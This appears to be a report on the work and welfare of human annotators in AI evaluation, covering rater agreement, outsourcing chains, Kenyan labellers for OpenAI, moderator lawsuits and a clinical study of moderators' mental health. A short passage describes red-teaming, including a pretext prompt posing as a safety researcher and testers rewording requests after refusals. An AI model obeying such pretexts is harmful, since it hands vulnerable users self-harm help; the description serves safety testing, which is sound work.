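# The Limits of Human Annotators in AI Evaluation: Harmful Content, Insecure Work and Scarce Expertise

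## What human annotators do in AI evaluation

An AI evaluation tests what a model can do, or how it behaves when someone asks for something it should refuse. A developer or an outside body collects questions, runs them through the model and scores the answers. A benchmark is a fixed set of such questions with a scoring method. Annotators do much of the work. They are people paid to label, write, compare or grade data and model outputs, and those who grade are called raters.

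Language models now do a large share of the grading, and published research gives some idea of how much people still do. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, analysed 3,334 papers on text generation from four conferences between 2020 and 2025. Over that period the share of papers with human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%. The share with an automated grader, meaning a language model that labels or scores outputs in place of a person, rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025. Researchers who used an automated grader were 1.28 times as likely as others to use human evaluation too, after adjustment for year, task and venue, so automated graders have not simply replaced people. But in 2025 researchers compared the grader's scores with human ones in only 16% of papers, or about a third of those with a grader.

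The human part of an AI evaluation is often small. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) read 284 papers on long-form text and found that the most common number of annotators was three and the median sample was 170 outputs. These are academic papers. Companies publish less about their own testing, but the numbers they do report can be larger. More than 170 clinicians contributed to the work behind OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).

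### One test item from start to finish

Human annotators write questions and reference answers, try to provoke failures, grade outputs, and check an automated grader's labels against their own. A single item can involve all four tasks.

AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the nonprofit MLCommons, covers 12 categories of hazard. One is suicide and self-harm, which includes disordered eating. MLCommons hired three main suppliers to produce 24,000 prompts (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, *AILuminate*, 2025). One of their writers might play a vulnerable user who asks how to hide skipped meals from the family, then write a second version in which the user claims, as a pretext, to be a safety researcher. For a factual question, the writer would also supply the correct answer. A response to this prompt is instead held to a written rule that it may give information about self-harm but may not "enable,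 encourage, or endorse" it. Some projects also ask experts for a model answer, as OpenAI did when its clinicians wrote ideal responses to mental-health prompts.

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model produce harmful or faulty output in order to find its weaknesses. A red-teamer may reword a request after each refusal or spread it over several turns. Version 1.0 of AILuminate does not cover such expert adversaries, because each item consists of one prompt and one response. OpenAI hires outside testers for red-teaming. In *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) write that a tester typically submits the prompt and the resulting output, the type of failure, a risk level and the reasons for that level. The best finds become test items. After red-teamers got the image generator DALL-E 3 to produce self-harm imagery,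 among other failures, OpenAI had GPT-4 write many more prompts like theirs and built an automated test from the results.

Annotators then grade the response. Suppose the model declines to help, names a helpline, and lists warning signs for worried relatives, including the tricks people use to hide a missed meal. Under AILuminate's guidance, raters should judge the response and not the prompt, set their own beliefs aside, and pass common knowledge. They should fail anything beyond common knowledge that would help a person hurt themselves, and flag what they cannot decide. The list of tricks could pass or fail under these rules. Most teams want more than one opinion on such cases. *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026) had three experts in safety work label every response separately and took the majority label as the human standard.

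The fourth role is checking grades given by language models, and its scale varies a good deal. At MLCommons, several models grade responses jointly and people rate a small percentage to verify the results, because having people grade every response would be slow and hard to repeat. For *IndicSafe* (2026), a benchmark in South Asian languages, eighteen bilingual annotators labelled 3,000 outputs, a 5% sample. For *BabelSafe* (2026), another multilingual benchmark, ten annotators judged each sampled item at $12 an hour, after being screened for first language and a high approval rate on earlier tasks. The team had built the model responses to be close to the line between safe and unsafe, and 72.6% of individual judgments on them matched the benchmark's label. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) examines how to manage with fewer human labels, but even it keeps expert ratings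 as the standard for safety and mental health.

By the end of an evaluation, a writer, a red-teamer, a rater and a checker may all have read about hiding skipped meals. Automation removes most of the rater's reading. It can also reduce how much the others read, but the cases left for people are often ambiguous.

### Measuring agreement between raters

When two raters split on an item like this one, either the item is hard or one of them has made a mistake. Inter-rater agreement shows how often raters give the same item the same label, or how far they do so beyond chance. The simplest version is a percentage. Say two raters label the same 100 responses:

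| | Rater B: unsafe | Rater B: safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: unsafe** | 5 | 5 |
| **Rater A: safe** | 5 | 85 |

They agree on 90 of 100, which sounds good. But each of them calls 90% of the responses safe, and two people who handed out labels at random in those proportions would agree on most of them anyway: 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for "safe" plus 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 for "unsafe", or 82% in all. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

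κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Kappa is 0.44 here, despite 90% agreement, because the raters agree on only five of the 15 responses that at least one of them called unsafe. If half the sample had been unsafe, with 45 shared "unsafe" labels, 45 shared "safe" labels and ten disagreements, agreement would still be 90%, but chance agreement would drop to 50% and kappa would rise to 0.80.

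Real figures show the same gap. Mei and colleagues' annotators agreed on 81% of yes-or-no questions, with a kappa of 0.51. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), where the researchers drew 100 examples from both the true and the false answers, two people each agreed with the automated grader 95–96% of the time, with kappas of 0.90 to 0.92. A safety test of a model that usually refuses will tend to look like the lopsided table above, so a percentage alone overstates how reliable the raters are. OpenAI gives only percentages for its clinicians, who agreed 71–77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. If they had rejected half the responses, kappa would be roughly 0.42 to 0.54, and it would be lower with a more lopsided split.

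Neither number measures correctness. Raters with the same blind spot can agree on a wrong answer, and Mei and colleagues point out that disagreement can come from a subjective question as easily as from unclear instructions.

### Training labels and evaluation labels

Developers use training labels to change a model and evaluation labels to measure one, but for the annotator the two can be the same task. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes a worker in India whose job was to analyse, validate and compare two answers, and the developer could use that comparison for either purpose. One workforce often does both kinds of labelling because the skill, software and supplier are the same. *Where does AI come from?* (2025) describes workers who prepare data "to train and test models" and also check quality. Both uses can also occur within a single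 benchmark, since MLCommons uses human labels to check its automated grader and to improve it.

Evidence about one kind of work therefore applies only partly to the other. A graphic passage is equally disturbing to read whether the label is used for training or testing, and the contract with the vendor may be identical. But training usually takes far more labels than testing, so one annotator may spend months on material that another sees for an afternoon. Errors can also matter more in testing. A few wrong labels in a reference set of 170 change the score of every model measured against it, while one wrong label among many thousands in a training set may have little effect.

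Evaluation work is also less well documented than dataset building. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, extracted 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers. Researchers who collected human judgments to evaluate a model left out details of recruitment, pay, training and quality control more often than those building a dataset. These omissions do not prove bad practice, but without the details an outsider cannot tell whether the practice was good or bad.

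### From developer to worker

Few annotators work directly for the company whose model they test. In *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, an investigation for the Dutch research group SOMO, Silva found at least 30 companies that supply human data work to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The count is based on public sources and is probably too low.

The AI developer decides what the task contains, how to grade it, when it is due and what the contract is worth. A vendor hires or contracts annotators and sells their work to AI developers. The vendor sets the wage, but its freedom to do so is limited because a single client sometimes provides between 14% and 48% of its revenue and can take its business elsewhere. Many vendors run or recruit through a crowdsourcing platform, a website where anyone who passes basic checks can take short paid tasks.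 Workers on these platforms are usually independent contractors who earn a fee per task, and only if the client approves the result. Workers who spoke to ADM+S, an Australian research centre, did not know whether a person or an AI system assessed their work, and had minimal rights to appeal.

The chain can be longer than this. WageIndicator's *Data workers and AI* gives the example of a US company that passes recruitment to a Chinese platform, which passes it on to a Japanese one. The worker at the end of the chain decides whether to accept a task and how long to keep working. In a 2022 survey of workers in the Global South that AlgorithmWatch cites, respondents spent 22.7 hours a week on their platform and were not paid for 7.8 of them.

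Developers can require psychological support in their contracts, vendors can provide it, and platforms can add a hotline, but each can also leave it to the others. Amazon screens the vendors it recommends to cloud customers for cybersecurity and non-disclosure agreements, but Silva found no indication that it screens for labour conditions. Amazon replied that its supply chain standards bind all suppliers and require safe working conditions. The vendor Appen replied that it pays at least the equivalent of the local minimum wage and offers wellness services on demand to people on sensitive projects. GIZ (2026), the German development agency, consulted stakeholders in South Asia, Southeast Asia and Sub-Saharan Africa and judged access to trauma-informed support "extremely limited". It also found that non-disclosure agreements routinely keep workers from reporting harm.

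### Harm, insecurity and scarce expertise

Three constraints limit how far developers can rely on human annotators, and each makes the others worse. Reading some of the material harms annotators, much of the work is insecure, and the people best qualified to judge are few and expensive.

Ahmad and colleagues warn that red-teaming can cause psychological harm because testers must think like adversaries and handle harmful content, and they are especially worried about testers from marginalised groups. Jindal, Shrawgi and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, say people from these groups have "unique expertise in identifying harmful content". Both teams are stating a concern here, not reporting a measurement. The eating-disorder item shows how the same tester could be both expert and vulnerable. Someone who has lived with the illness may see at once that the list of warning signs doubles as a set of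 instructions, but may also be most at risk from reading fifty such lists.

Professional expertise is scarce because raters need to know more to catch models' mistakes as the models improve. The cost of each judgment rises with the expert's wage and the time it takes. Kunilovskaya and colleagues estimated that even a small job, labelling 72 annotation tasks described in 41 papers, took about €6,300 of staff time.

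Pay tends to depend on credentials rather than exposure to harmful content. Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), an AFP report, describes a Venezuelan worker in Colombia who earns five to 25 US cents per task, and cites listings of $30 to $50 an hour for experts in biology or Malay. Stanford HAI's *Exploring the Complex Ethical Challenges of Data Annotation* (2024) describes a doctoral student who earned $100 an hour writing hard reasoning questions for OpenAI, after reading reports of contractors elsewhere earning $1 to $2. These are individual cases, not survey results, but if they are at all typical, a nurse or a speaker of a rare language has little reason to read self-harm text at the lowest rate. However, ADM+S describes professionals whom a poor job market has pushed into labelling. They may well leave when the market improves, so a developer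 cannot count on having the same qualified raters next year.

Insecure work also weakens the most common safeguard, the right to refuse a task. Scale AI, a large US vendor, told AFP that it always warns workers about sensitive topics in advance and that they can stop a task at any time. But refusing is harder for annotators who need the fee. For some, this work is their main income, and the riskier project may pay best. Members of Turkopticon, a worker-run nonprofit, told the Stanford students about a worker who unexpectedly had to classify images of suicide, without guidance or informed consent.

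## Kenyan workers who labelled toxic text for OpenAI

OpenAI also relied on a right to refuse when it hired Sama, a San Francisco vendor with a large office in Nairobi. Sama labels data for clients such as Google, Meta and Microsoft and markets itself as an "ethical AI" company. From November 2021, OpenAI sent it tens of thousands of passages of text, some of which described child sexual abuse, murder, suicide or torture in graphic detail. Most of what is known about the job comes from a TIME magazine investigation, *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), which drew on hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and on interviews with four anonymous Sama employees.

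OpenAI wanted the labels to train a filter. Its earlier model GPT-3 had learned from text scraped off the internet and was prone to violent, sexist and racist remarks. With enough labelled examples of violence, hate speech and sexual abuse, a second AI system could learn to recognise such text. OpenAI built this detector into ChatGPT to catch toxic output before it reached the user, and also used the work to help clean its training data.

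### Pay, workload and counselling

OpenAI signed three contracts worth about $200,000 in total and agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour. Around three dozen annotators worked in three teams, one each for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Most were "agents", the most junior grade. An agent earned a basic salary of 21,000 Kenyan shillings ($170) a month, a bonus of about $70 because the material was explicit, and commission for speed and accuracy. That came to at least $1.32 an hour after tax, or $1.44 for an agent who beat every target. Quality analysts, who checked the agents' labels, could reach $2. Sama disputed much of this:

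| | Documents and workers' accounts | Sama's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Take-home pay per hour | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful, according to all four workers; group sessions only, according to two | Individual and group sessions with licensed therapists, available at any time |

The evidence on pay is stronger than the evidence on workload. Perrigo saw payslips, and Sama would not say which roles earned close to $3.74, while the workload figure comes only from three employees' accounts. An annotator who reads 250 passages in a shift has just over two minutes for each, compared with nearly eight for one who reads 70. The difference matters because the passages ran from about 100 words to well over 1,000.

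All four workers said the job had scarred them mentally. One man had recurring visions after reading a graphic sexual passage and called the experience "torture." The workers said they rarely saw a counsellor because of pressure to be more productive, and one said that managers repeatedly refused requests for one-to-one counselling. Four interviews cannot show how common such harm was among three dozen workers, but they do show that counselling offered by an employer may be hard to use in practice.

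OpenAI replied that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support. It said it had understood that Sama offered individual counselling, limited exposure to explicit content and let workers opt out of any task without penalty. Sama said the $12.50 covered all its costs, including infrastructure, benefits and team leaders.

### How the contract ended

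In February 2022 Sama began a second job for OpenAI, a pilot to collect sexual and violent images. It delivered 1,400 images and received $787.50. According to a billing document, some fell into OpenAI's category for child sexual abuse. Sama said OpenAI had mentioned illegal categories only after the work began. When its East African team raised concerns, Sama said, it stopped the pilot and cancelled all other OpenAI projects. OpenAI said it had never wanted such images and blamed a miscommunication. It also said it could not confirm what the files contained because it had not opened them.

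Four Sama employees said their managers gave a different reason for the decision, a TIME investigation into Sama's work for Facebook. TIME published it on 14 February, and three days later Sama's chief executive told senior colleagues that the company would be "winding down the OpenAI work". Both explanations could be true, and the timing does not show which mattered more.

Sama delivered its last labels in March 2022, eight months early. Some annotators lost their jobs, but most moved to lower-paid projects without the explicit-content bonus, which had made up more than a quarter of an agent's pay before commission. One worker recalled a meeting where managers said they no longer wanted to expose staff to such content, and staff replied that the work "was a way to provide for our families".

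### Why a filter matters to evaluation

The annotators labelled passages that seem to have come largely from the internet. Their labels were training labels, in the terms used earlier, because they were used to train a detector rather than to grade ChatGPT.

Still, the job resembled a safety rater's and included similarly hard cases. In March 2022 an annotator asked OpenAI's researchers whether to label a story as sexual violence when it began with a rape but the victim's consent later became ambiguous. The document Perrigo saw contains no reply. A filter that detects toxic outputs also does nearly the same job as an automated safety grader, so someone has to read toxic text before either can work.

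The case became a reference point mainly because the public could see both what the client paid and what the workers earned. OpenAI does not name its vendors, and outsiders rarely see both figures. When Kenya's parliament later took up a bill on outsourcing, TechCabal's *Kenya proposes new law to hold outsourcing firms liable for employee claims* again compared the workers' $2 an hour with the $12 an hour the client paid.

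### Who answers for outsourced harm

OpenAI left pay and counselling to its vendor. Meta used the same vendor for Facebook's content moderators, who review posts and decide whether to remove them, and has argued in the Kenyan courts that it is not responsible for these workers. The lawsuits concern the moderators, not the annotators on the OpenAI project, but the rulings could determine whether any client of an outsourcing firm is liable for what happens at the firm.

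Daniel Motaung, a former moderator, sued Meta and Sama in 2022. He argued that Meta set the working conditions and used outsourcing to keep its distance from them. In February 2023 the Employment and Labour Relations Court refused to drop Meta from the case, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The month before, Sama had announced that it would leave content moderation and not renew a $3.9 million contract with Facebook. More than 180 moderators lost their jobs. MyJoyOnline reported that they also sued, alleging that Sama had dismissed them for trying to organise a union and that Majorel, the next contractor, had blacklisted them.

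The moderators won an early ruling in June 2023, before any trial, when Judge Byram Ongaya found that Facebook was their "true employer". According to *Huge ruling in Kenyan court threatens global model of outsourced content moderation* (2023) by Foxglove, a British nonprofit that backs the moderators, this was probably the first ruling of its kind in the world. The two sides then tried mediation, which failed in October when the moderators rejected an offer as too low. In December a judge found that Meta was not in contempt of court for failing to pay them, according to DW's *Kenya* (2023).

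Meta meanwhile challenged the court's power to hear the cases. It argued that it was a foreign company with no business in Kenya, and that an agent had hired the moderators, even if Meta benefited from their work. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal rejected its appeals in both cases. The ruling allows the moderators to sue Meta in Kenya but does not decide whether Meta did anything wrong. Newsday put the compensation claim at $1.6 billion for some 185 people, about 400 times the value of the contract that Sama gave up.

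After that the cases moved slowly. The labour court was due to rule on both in February 2026 but postponed the ruling until April. Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026), dated 22 April, describes a procedural ruling in a case brought by 187 moderators. A summary of 27 April in Ground News' *Kenya* (2026) almost certainly concerns the same decision, but makes it sound like a final victory. It reports that the court had "ruled in favour of 187 former Facebook content moderators" over alleged labour rights violations.

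The court refused Sama's request to dismiss an amended version of Motaung's petition, and told Sama and Meta to respond to it. It also summoned several people who had given written evidence for the companies, so that the moderators' lawyers could question them. One is Laura O'Hanlon, a Meta director, who stated in her affidavit that Meta took no part in hiring or dismissing moderators. The moderators call this misleading. The point is central to their case, because it will be harder for Meta to deny responsibility as an employer if it helped decide who was hired or dismissed.

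The court did not find Meta or Sama liable for forced labour, trafficking, unlawful dismissal or damage to mental health, all of which the moderators allege. Their lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, said only that the ruling made a hearing possible, and no date had been set. Neither report mentions an appeal. In mid-November, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (Ngugi, 2026) still described the dispute as a test of whether Meta can avoid responsibility for the welfare of people it never formally employed. Another 30 former moderators have sued Meta and Sama for 3.6 billion shillings (Muthoni, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*).

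### The bill on outsourcing firms

Parliament may settle the question before the court does. In November 2024, two months after Meta lost its appeal, Senate Majority Leader Aaron Cheruiyot introduced the Business Laws (Amendment) Bill. One provision would make an outsourcing firm answerable for "any claim raised by an employee" about the employment contract and bar it from arguing in its defence that someone else had benefited from the work. SOMO's *Kenya*, part of a series on technology lobbying, concludes that workers could then sue Sama but not Meta. The Standard's *Ruto's push to protect Big Tech sparks constitutional showdown* also says clause 10 would make local outsourcing agents "solely liable".

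TechCabal presented the same bill as a way to hold outsourcing firms to account. The words SOMO quotes partly support this reading, since they would give workers a local company to sue, with one fewer defence available to it. The quoted words do not mention the client, and a court could take the vendor's responsibility to rule out a claim against the client. That would be a serious loss for workers, because the client shapes the work and usually has far more money.

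President William Ruto made the bill's purpose fairly clear at a public meeting in December 2024, when he complained that people had taken Sama to court and promised that "nobody will take you to court again on any matter". His promise does not match the clause, which would leave Sama as the only company that workers could certainly sue. Cheruiyot defended the bill more generally, saying that it responded to requests from industry and would make Kenya more attractive to investors. Meta has denied lobbying for it.

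Majority Leader Kimani Ichung'wah defended the bill in the National Assembly on other grounds, arguing that Clause 10 would extend the legal definitions of employee and employer to remote workers. He said the current law overlooks them because it is written for people with an appointment letter and a physical workplace (allAfrica, *Kenya*, 2026). If he is right, some annotators could become employees in law but lose the right to sue the company whose data they label. Mutemi accepts that the law needs to cover new kinds of work, but she said in Nation's *Kenyan draft law sparks outrage for shielding tech companies from lawsuits* (2025) that this bill gives workers no protection.

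The Senate passed the bill on 7 August 2025, according to Mzalendo's parliamentary tracker (*The Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2024*). It has not become law, but a different bill with the same name did in December 2024. The Oversight Lab, a Kenyan group that Mutemi leads, and 35 other petitioners asked the High Court to stop the bill, arguing that the Senate had not properly consulted the public. Justice Bahati Mwamuye dismissed the petition in June 2026 as "premature, speculative, and legally unsustainable", since the National Assembly could still amend or reject the bill. *Court declines to halt controversial business laws bill* (Lawi, 2026) explains that the petitioners can return to court if parliament does violate their rights. In early July the bill was at its second reading in the Assembly, and debate was due to resume on 28 July, according to *How a new bill could deny gig workers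 employee protections* (Kipruto, 2026). If parliament passes the bill, it will still need the president's assent.

### Organising, and conditions in 2026

Alongside the lawsuits, workers have organised through the Data Labelers Association, which represents people who prepare and check data for AI companies. Its president, Joan Kinyua, joined Mutemi in August 2025 to oppose the outsourcing bill. By then workers had sent the Senate four detailed memoranda proposing changes, but it adopted none of the changes.

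The association wants better pay and benefits, better mental health services and an end to harsh non-disclosure agreements. Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, interviewed its secretary general, Michael Geoffrey Asia. Asia had spent eight hours a day describing pornography frame by frame for a data labelling company. He then worked a second job posing as an AI companion and exchanging sexual messages with strangers. An algorithm assigned his personas. He described insomnia, post-traumatic stress and a loss of sexual feeling that damaged his marriage. This is one man's account, and his second job was not annotation, but the first was similar to Sama's work for OpenAI.

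Pay does not seem to have improved. Koebler writes that Kenyan data labellers often earn "just a few dollars a day". An agent on the OpenAI project took home about $12 for a nine-hour shift. The figures are not strictly comparable, because Koebler's covers many kinds of work and doesn't specify hours, and Sama's agents had monthly salaries. But nothing in Koebler's figure suggests that the publicity of 2023 raised wages across the industry.

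The jobs are not more secure either. In April 2026 Sama announced that it would lay off 1,108 people in Nairobi after losing a contract with Meta. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reports that Sama had tried to keep the work.

### Better than the alternatives?

Defenders of the industry argue that these jobs pay better than other work the annotators could find. Sama claims to have helped lift more than 50,000 people out of poverty, and Cheruiyot says the sector could one day employ millions. Opponents of the lawsuits add that foreign companies will go elsewhere if courts hold them liable for their vendors. The annotators who objected when Sama cancelled the OpenAI work give this argument some support, since they knew how bad the material was and still wanted the income.

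The wage figures support it less well. Kenya has no universal minimum wage, but at the time a receptionist in Nairobi was entitled to at least $1.52 an hour. An agent on the OpenAI project took home $1.32 to $1.44, and the lowest figure in Sama's reply, $1.46, is also below the receptionist's minimum. The comparison is rough, because the Sama figures are after tax and a receptionist's job may be hard to get. Still, the most junior annotators earned little or no more than they would have in ordinary office work.

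The consequences of losing the job also depend on the worker. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) describes a Facebook moderator at Sama who had taught science to university students in his home country. For migrants like him, dismissal could mean having to leave Kenya and losing the chance to pursue a claim in court. Someone in that position is unlikely to refuse a disturbing task, even if the contract clearly allows it.

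Even where the pay is better, most of the workers' complaints remain, because they concern counselling, workload, the freedom to organise and who is liable when someone falls ill. A job can be the best on offer and still do harm that the client could afford to prevent. Mutemi told SOMO that companies influence Kenyan law by threatening to remove jobs from an economy where people are desperate for them. The threat is credible, since Meta's moderation work moved to Ghana after the moderators sued, according to a media investigation that SOMO cites. A court victory in Nairobi may compensate the people who worked there, but it will not protect people who do the same job in another country.

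## A clinical study of people who review disturbing content

To find out how common the harm described by the Kenyan workers is, researchers need to measure symptoms in a larger group and, ideally, compare that group with people who do similar work without the disturbing content. Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025) did both in *I've Seen Enough*. The team, psychologists at the University of Washington with funding from Microsoft, studied content moderators rather than annotators who grade model outputs. But the jobs overlap, and there is little other research. In *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review*, Gonzalez and Matias (2025) found only a few very recent studies that had tried to measure or improve reviewers' well-being.

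### When exposure through a screen counts as trauma

Unlike most psychiatric diagnoses, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) requires a particular kind of cause as well as symptoms. DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, defines this cause in Criterion A as exposure to actual or threatened death, serious injury or sexual violence. A person can meet the criterion by living through the event, witnessing it in person, learning that it happened to a close relative or friend, or having "repeated or extreme exposure to aversive details" of it. The manual's examples of this last kind of exposure are first responders who collect human remains and police officers who repeatedly encounter details of child abuse.

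A note to the criterion, reproduced in SAMHSA's *DSM-5 Diagnostic Criteria for PTSD* (2014), excludes exposure to such details through electronic media, television, films or pictures, "unless this exposure is work related". A moderator who has to watch videos of killings all week can therefore meet the criterion, unlike someone who watches one at home. The revised manual, DSM-5-TR, keeps the exception, according to Epocrates' *DSM-5-TR Diagnostic Criteria for Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* (2024).

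Besides exposure to trauma, a PTSD diagnosis requires at least one intrusion symptom, such as unwanted memories or nightmares, at least one kind of avoidance, two or more negative changes in thinking or mood, and two or more changes in arousal, such as broken sleep or being constantly on guard. These symptoms must last over a month and cause significant distress or impairment. Most people who go through a potentially traumatic event never meet these criteria, and Gauthier and colleagues cite a figure of about 4% who do.

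Doctors have diagnosed PTSD in moderators. Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues (2024) describe a case from Barcelona in *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation*. Courts and insurers also recognise the diagnosis, and Gonzalez and Matias note that companies have paid tens of millions of dollars in settlements to moderators diagnosed with PTSD.

### A survey of 166 moderators at international contractors

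For their first study, Gauthier and colleagues emailed moderators in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines who worked for contractors linked to a major technology company. Participants had to have moderated potentially distressing content for at least six hours a week over the past three months. They filled in one online survey and received $50. Nearly three quarters were men, the average age was 28, and four in five had a degree. On a typical day they spent three hours on distressing material. About 90% reviewed pornographic or explicit content, 68% terrorism and 66% the physical or sexual abuse of children.

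The PTSD questionnaire asks about traumatic events at any time in a person's life and then about symptoms over the past two weeks. A score of 27.5 or more out of 80 counts as "probable PTSD", and 43 of the 166 moderators (25.9%) scored that high. Among the 90 people who reported a trauma that meets Criterion A, which could have happened outside work, the share was 47.8%. The paper at one point wrongly describes this figure as about half the sample.

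The team measured depression with the PHQ-9, which scores each of nine symptoms from 0 to 3 by how often it occurred in the past two weeks. A total of 10 or more suggests major depression, and 48.5% of the moderators scored that high. Physical complaints, such as headaches and stomach trouble, were at least moderate for 68.7% of the moderators. The average moderator scored below the cut-off for both PTSD and depression.

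A score above a cut-off is not a diagnosis. How far it overstates the problem depends on the test and on how common the illness is:

share above the cut-off = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

*Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool* (Köse, Petzold and colleagues, 2025) gives the PHQ-9 a sensitivity and a specificity of about 85% each at a cut-off of 10. This means the test detects about 85% of people with depression and correctly rules it out in about 85% of people without it. If 8.4% of a population is depressed, roughly the US rate, these figures would put 21% above the cut-off, two and a half times the true share. If half of a population is depressed, false positives and missed cases cancel out. The moderators' 48.5% would therefore need hardly any correction if the test works as well for them as for the patients in the studies behind the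 85%, but the American interviews give some reason to doubt that it does.

### Interviews with 45 workers near Seattle

The second study compared 19 moderators in the Seattle area with 26 people in technical support, customer service or data labelling who did not expect to see distressing content. The groups were similar in age, education, income and working hours. More than half of each group earned at least $90,000 a year. Everyone answered the same questionnaires and had a diagnostic interview, the standard way to establish a psychiatric diagnosis in research. The interviewers were doctoral trainees in clinical psychology, and licensed psychologists reviewed their ratings every week. The team repeated the assessment three months later.

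| | International moderators (166) | US moderators (19) | US comparison workers (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable PTSD, questionnaire | 25.9% | 26.3% | 15.4% |
| Current PTSD, interview | – | 5.3% (1 person) | 0% |
| Probable depression, questionnaire | 48.5% | 42.1% | 30.8% |
| Current mood disorder, interview | – | 15.8% (3 people) | 0% |
| Past major depression, interview | – | 57.9% (11 people) | 26.9% (7 people) |
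| Moderate or worse physical symptoms | 68.7% | 89.5% | 50.0% |
| Hazardous drinking | 18.3% | 10.5% | 38.5% |

Gauthier and colleagues compare the moderators' questionnaire results with general-population rates of 0.2% to 8.4% for PTSD and 2.2% to 10.4% for depression. Those rates come from diagnostic interviews, so the comparison may exaggerate how much worse off moderators are. The American comparison workers took the same questionnaires. Moderators had higher rates of probable PTSD and depression than these workers, but the differences were not significant.

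The interviews also confirmed far fewer cases than the questionnaires suggested. Five US moderators had probable PTSD according to the questionnaire, but one had it at interview. Eight had probable depression, but three had a current mood disorder at interview. This is a known problem with PTSD screening. *Prevalence of post-traumatic stress disorder in healthcare workers before and during COVID-19* cites a study of 11,000 hospital workers in which the questionnaire substantially overestimated PTSD. If the US ratios held for the international sample, its rates would fall to about 5% for PTSD and 18% for depression. The PTSD rate would then be within the general-population range, while the depression rate would still be well above it. But ratios based on five and eight people are very rough, and the international moderators earned much less and worked in different conditions.

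Two of the paper's most striking figures come from these interviews, and both are weaker evidence than they appear. One is the difference in PTSD severity, d = 1.50. Cohen's d is the gap between two group averages divided by the typical spread of scores, and anything above 0.8 usually counts as large. Here the averages were 5.61 for moderators and 0.04 for the comparison group, on a scale from 0 to 80, so even the moderators' symptoms were mild on average. The method also made a gap almost inevitable, because interviewers rated symptoms only for people whose exposure met Criterion A. All 19 moderators qualified through their work, but only one comparison worker did, scoring 1. The other 25 were counted as zero, although about two thirds of the comparison group had reported a qualifying trauma on the questionnaire.

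The other figure is a risk ratio of 8.22 for a current mood disorder, meaning moderators were about eight times as likely to have one. It is based on three cases among moderators and none among comparison workers. A ratio cannot be calculated against zero without an adjustment, and counting the zero as half a person gives almost exactly the published number. If three cases had fallen at random among the 45 participants, all three would have been moderators about 7% of the time. The published p-value of 0.04 comes from a test that is unreliable with so few cases. Three months later, the groups no longer differed.

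The result for past major depression involves more people, 11 moderators and seven comparison workers. But nobody assessed the moderators before they took the job, so some of their depressive episodes may have happened before they started. People with a history of depression may also be more likely to become moderators, or more willing to join a study about moderation. Gauthier and colleagues state that their research does not show that moderation causes mental illness.

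The choice of comparison group may also have hidden some harm, because customer service is stressful too, and the comparison workers had more drinking problems than the moderators. Two other results suggest that the content itself caused harm. Moderators were more distressed than the comparison group by their worst work-related intrusive memory, and at three months they had more of these memories.

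### What predicted severity

To see who was worst affected, the team ran separate regressions for three sets of possible predictors: experiences at work, personal traits, and stress and coping. They report standardised coefficients, so a coefficient of 0.5 means that someone one standard deviation higher on the predictor scored half a standard deviation higher on the symptom scale, with the other predictors in the same set held constant.

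Negative automatic thoughts, such as "I'm a loser", were the strongest predictor, with coefficients of 0.39 to 0.74 across the two samples. Ongoing stress followed at 0.27 to 0.55, then avoidant coping, such as drinking or giving up on a problem, at 0.30 to 0.34. Some of the links with PTSD were not significant in the small American sample. A workplace culture that workers felt did not take wellness seriously was associated with worse depression (coefficients of 0.16 and 0.32 in absolute value) but not worse PTSD.

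The result for negative thoughts is partly circular. DSM-5 lists exaggerated beliefs such as "I am bad" among the symptoms of PTSD, and the PHQ-9 includes feelings of failure, so people with more of these thoughts would be expected to score higher for both PTSD and depression. The three-month follow-up does not solve this. Thoughts, stress and coping at the start predicted later symptoms, but the models did not adjust for initial symptom severity, so the later symptoms may simply have been a continuation of the earlier ones.

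The evidence on working conditions is weaker than the paper's abstract implies. According to the abstract, the findings "strongly implicate organizational context", but none of the work-related measures predicted symptoms three months later. In the international sample, the work measures together explained 21% of the variation in depression, while the traits explained 58%. Depression may also lead people to judge their employer more harshly.

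The number of hours a day participants spent on distressing content did not significantly predict any outcome, with coefficients ranging from 0.06 to 0.17. Gauthier and colleagues think the hours varied too little to reveal an effect, because most participants spent about four hours a day or less on such content, probably under caps set by employers. Controlling for the number of intrusive memories and the distress they caused may also have masked an effect. If longer exposure does harm by producing such memories, holding them constant removes much of that effect.

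### Dose against workplace conditions

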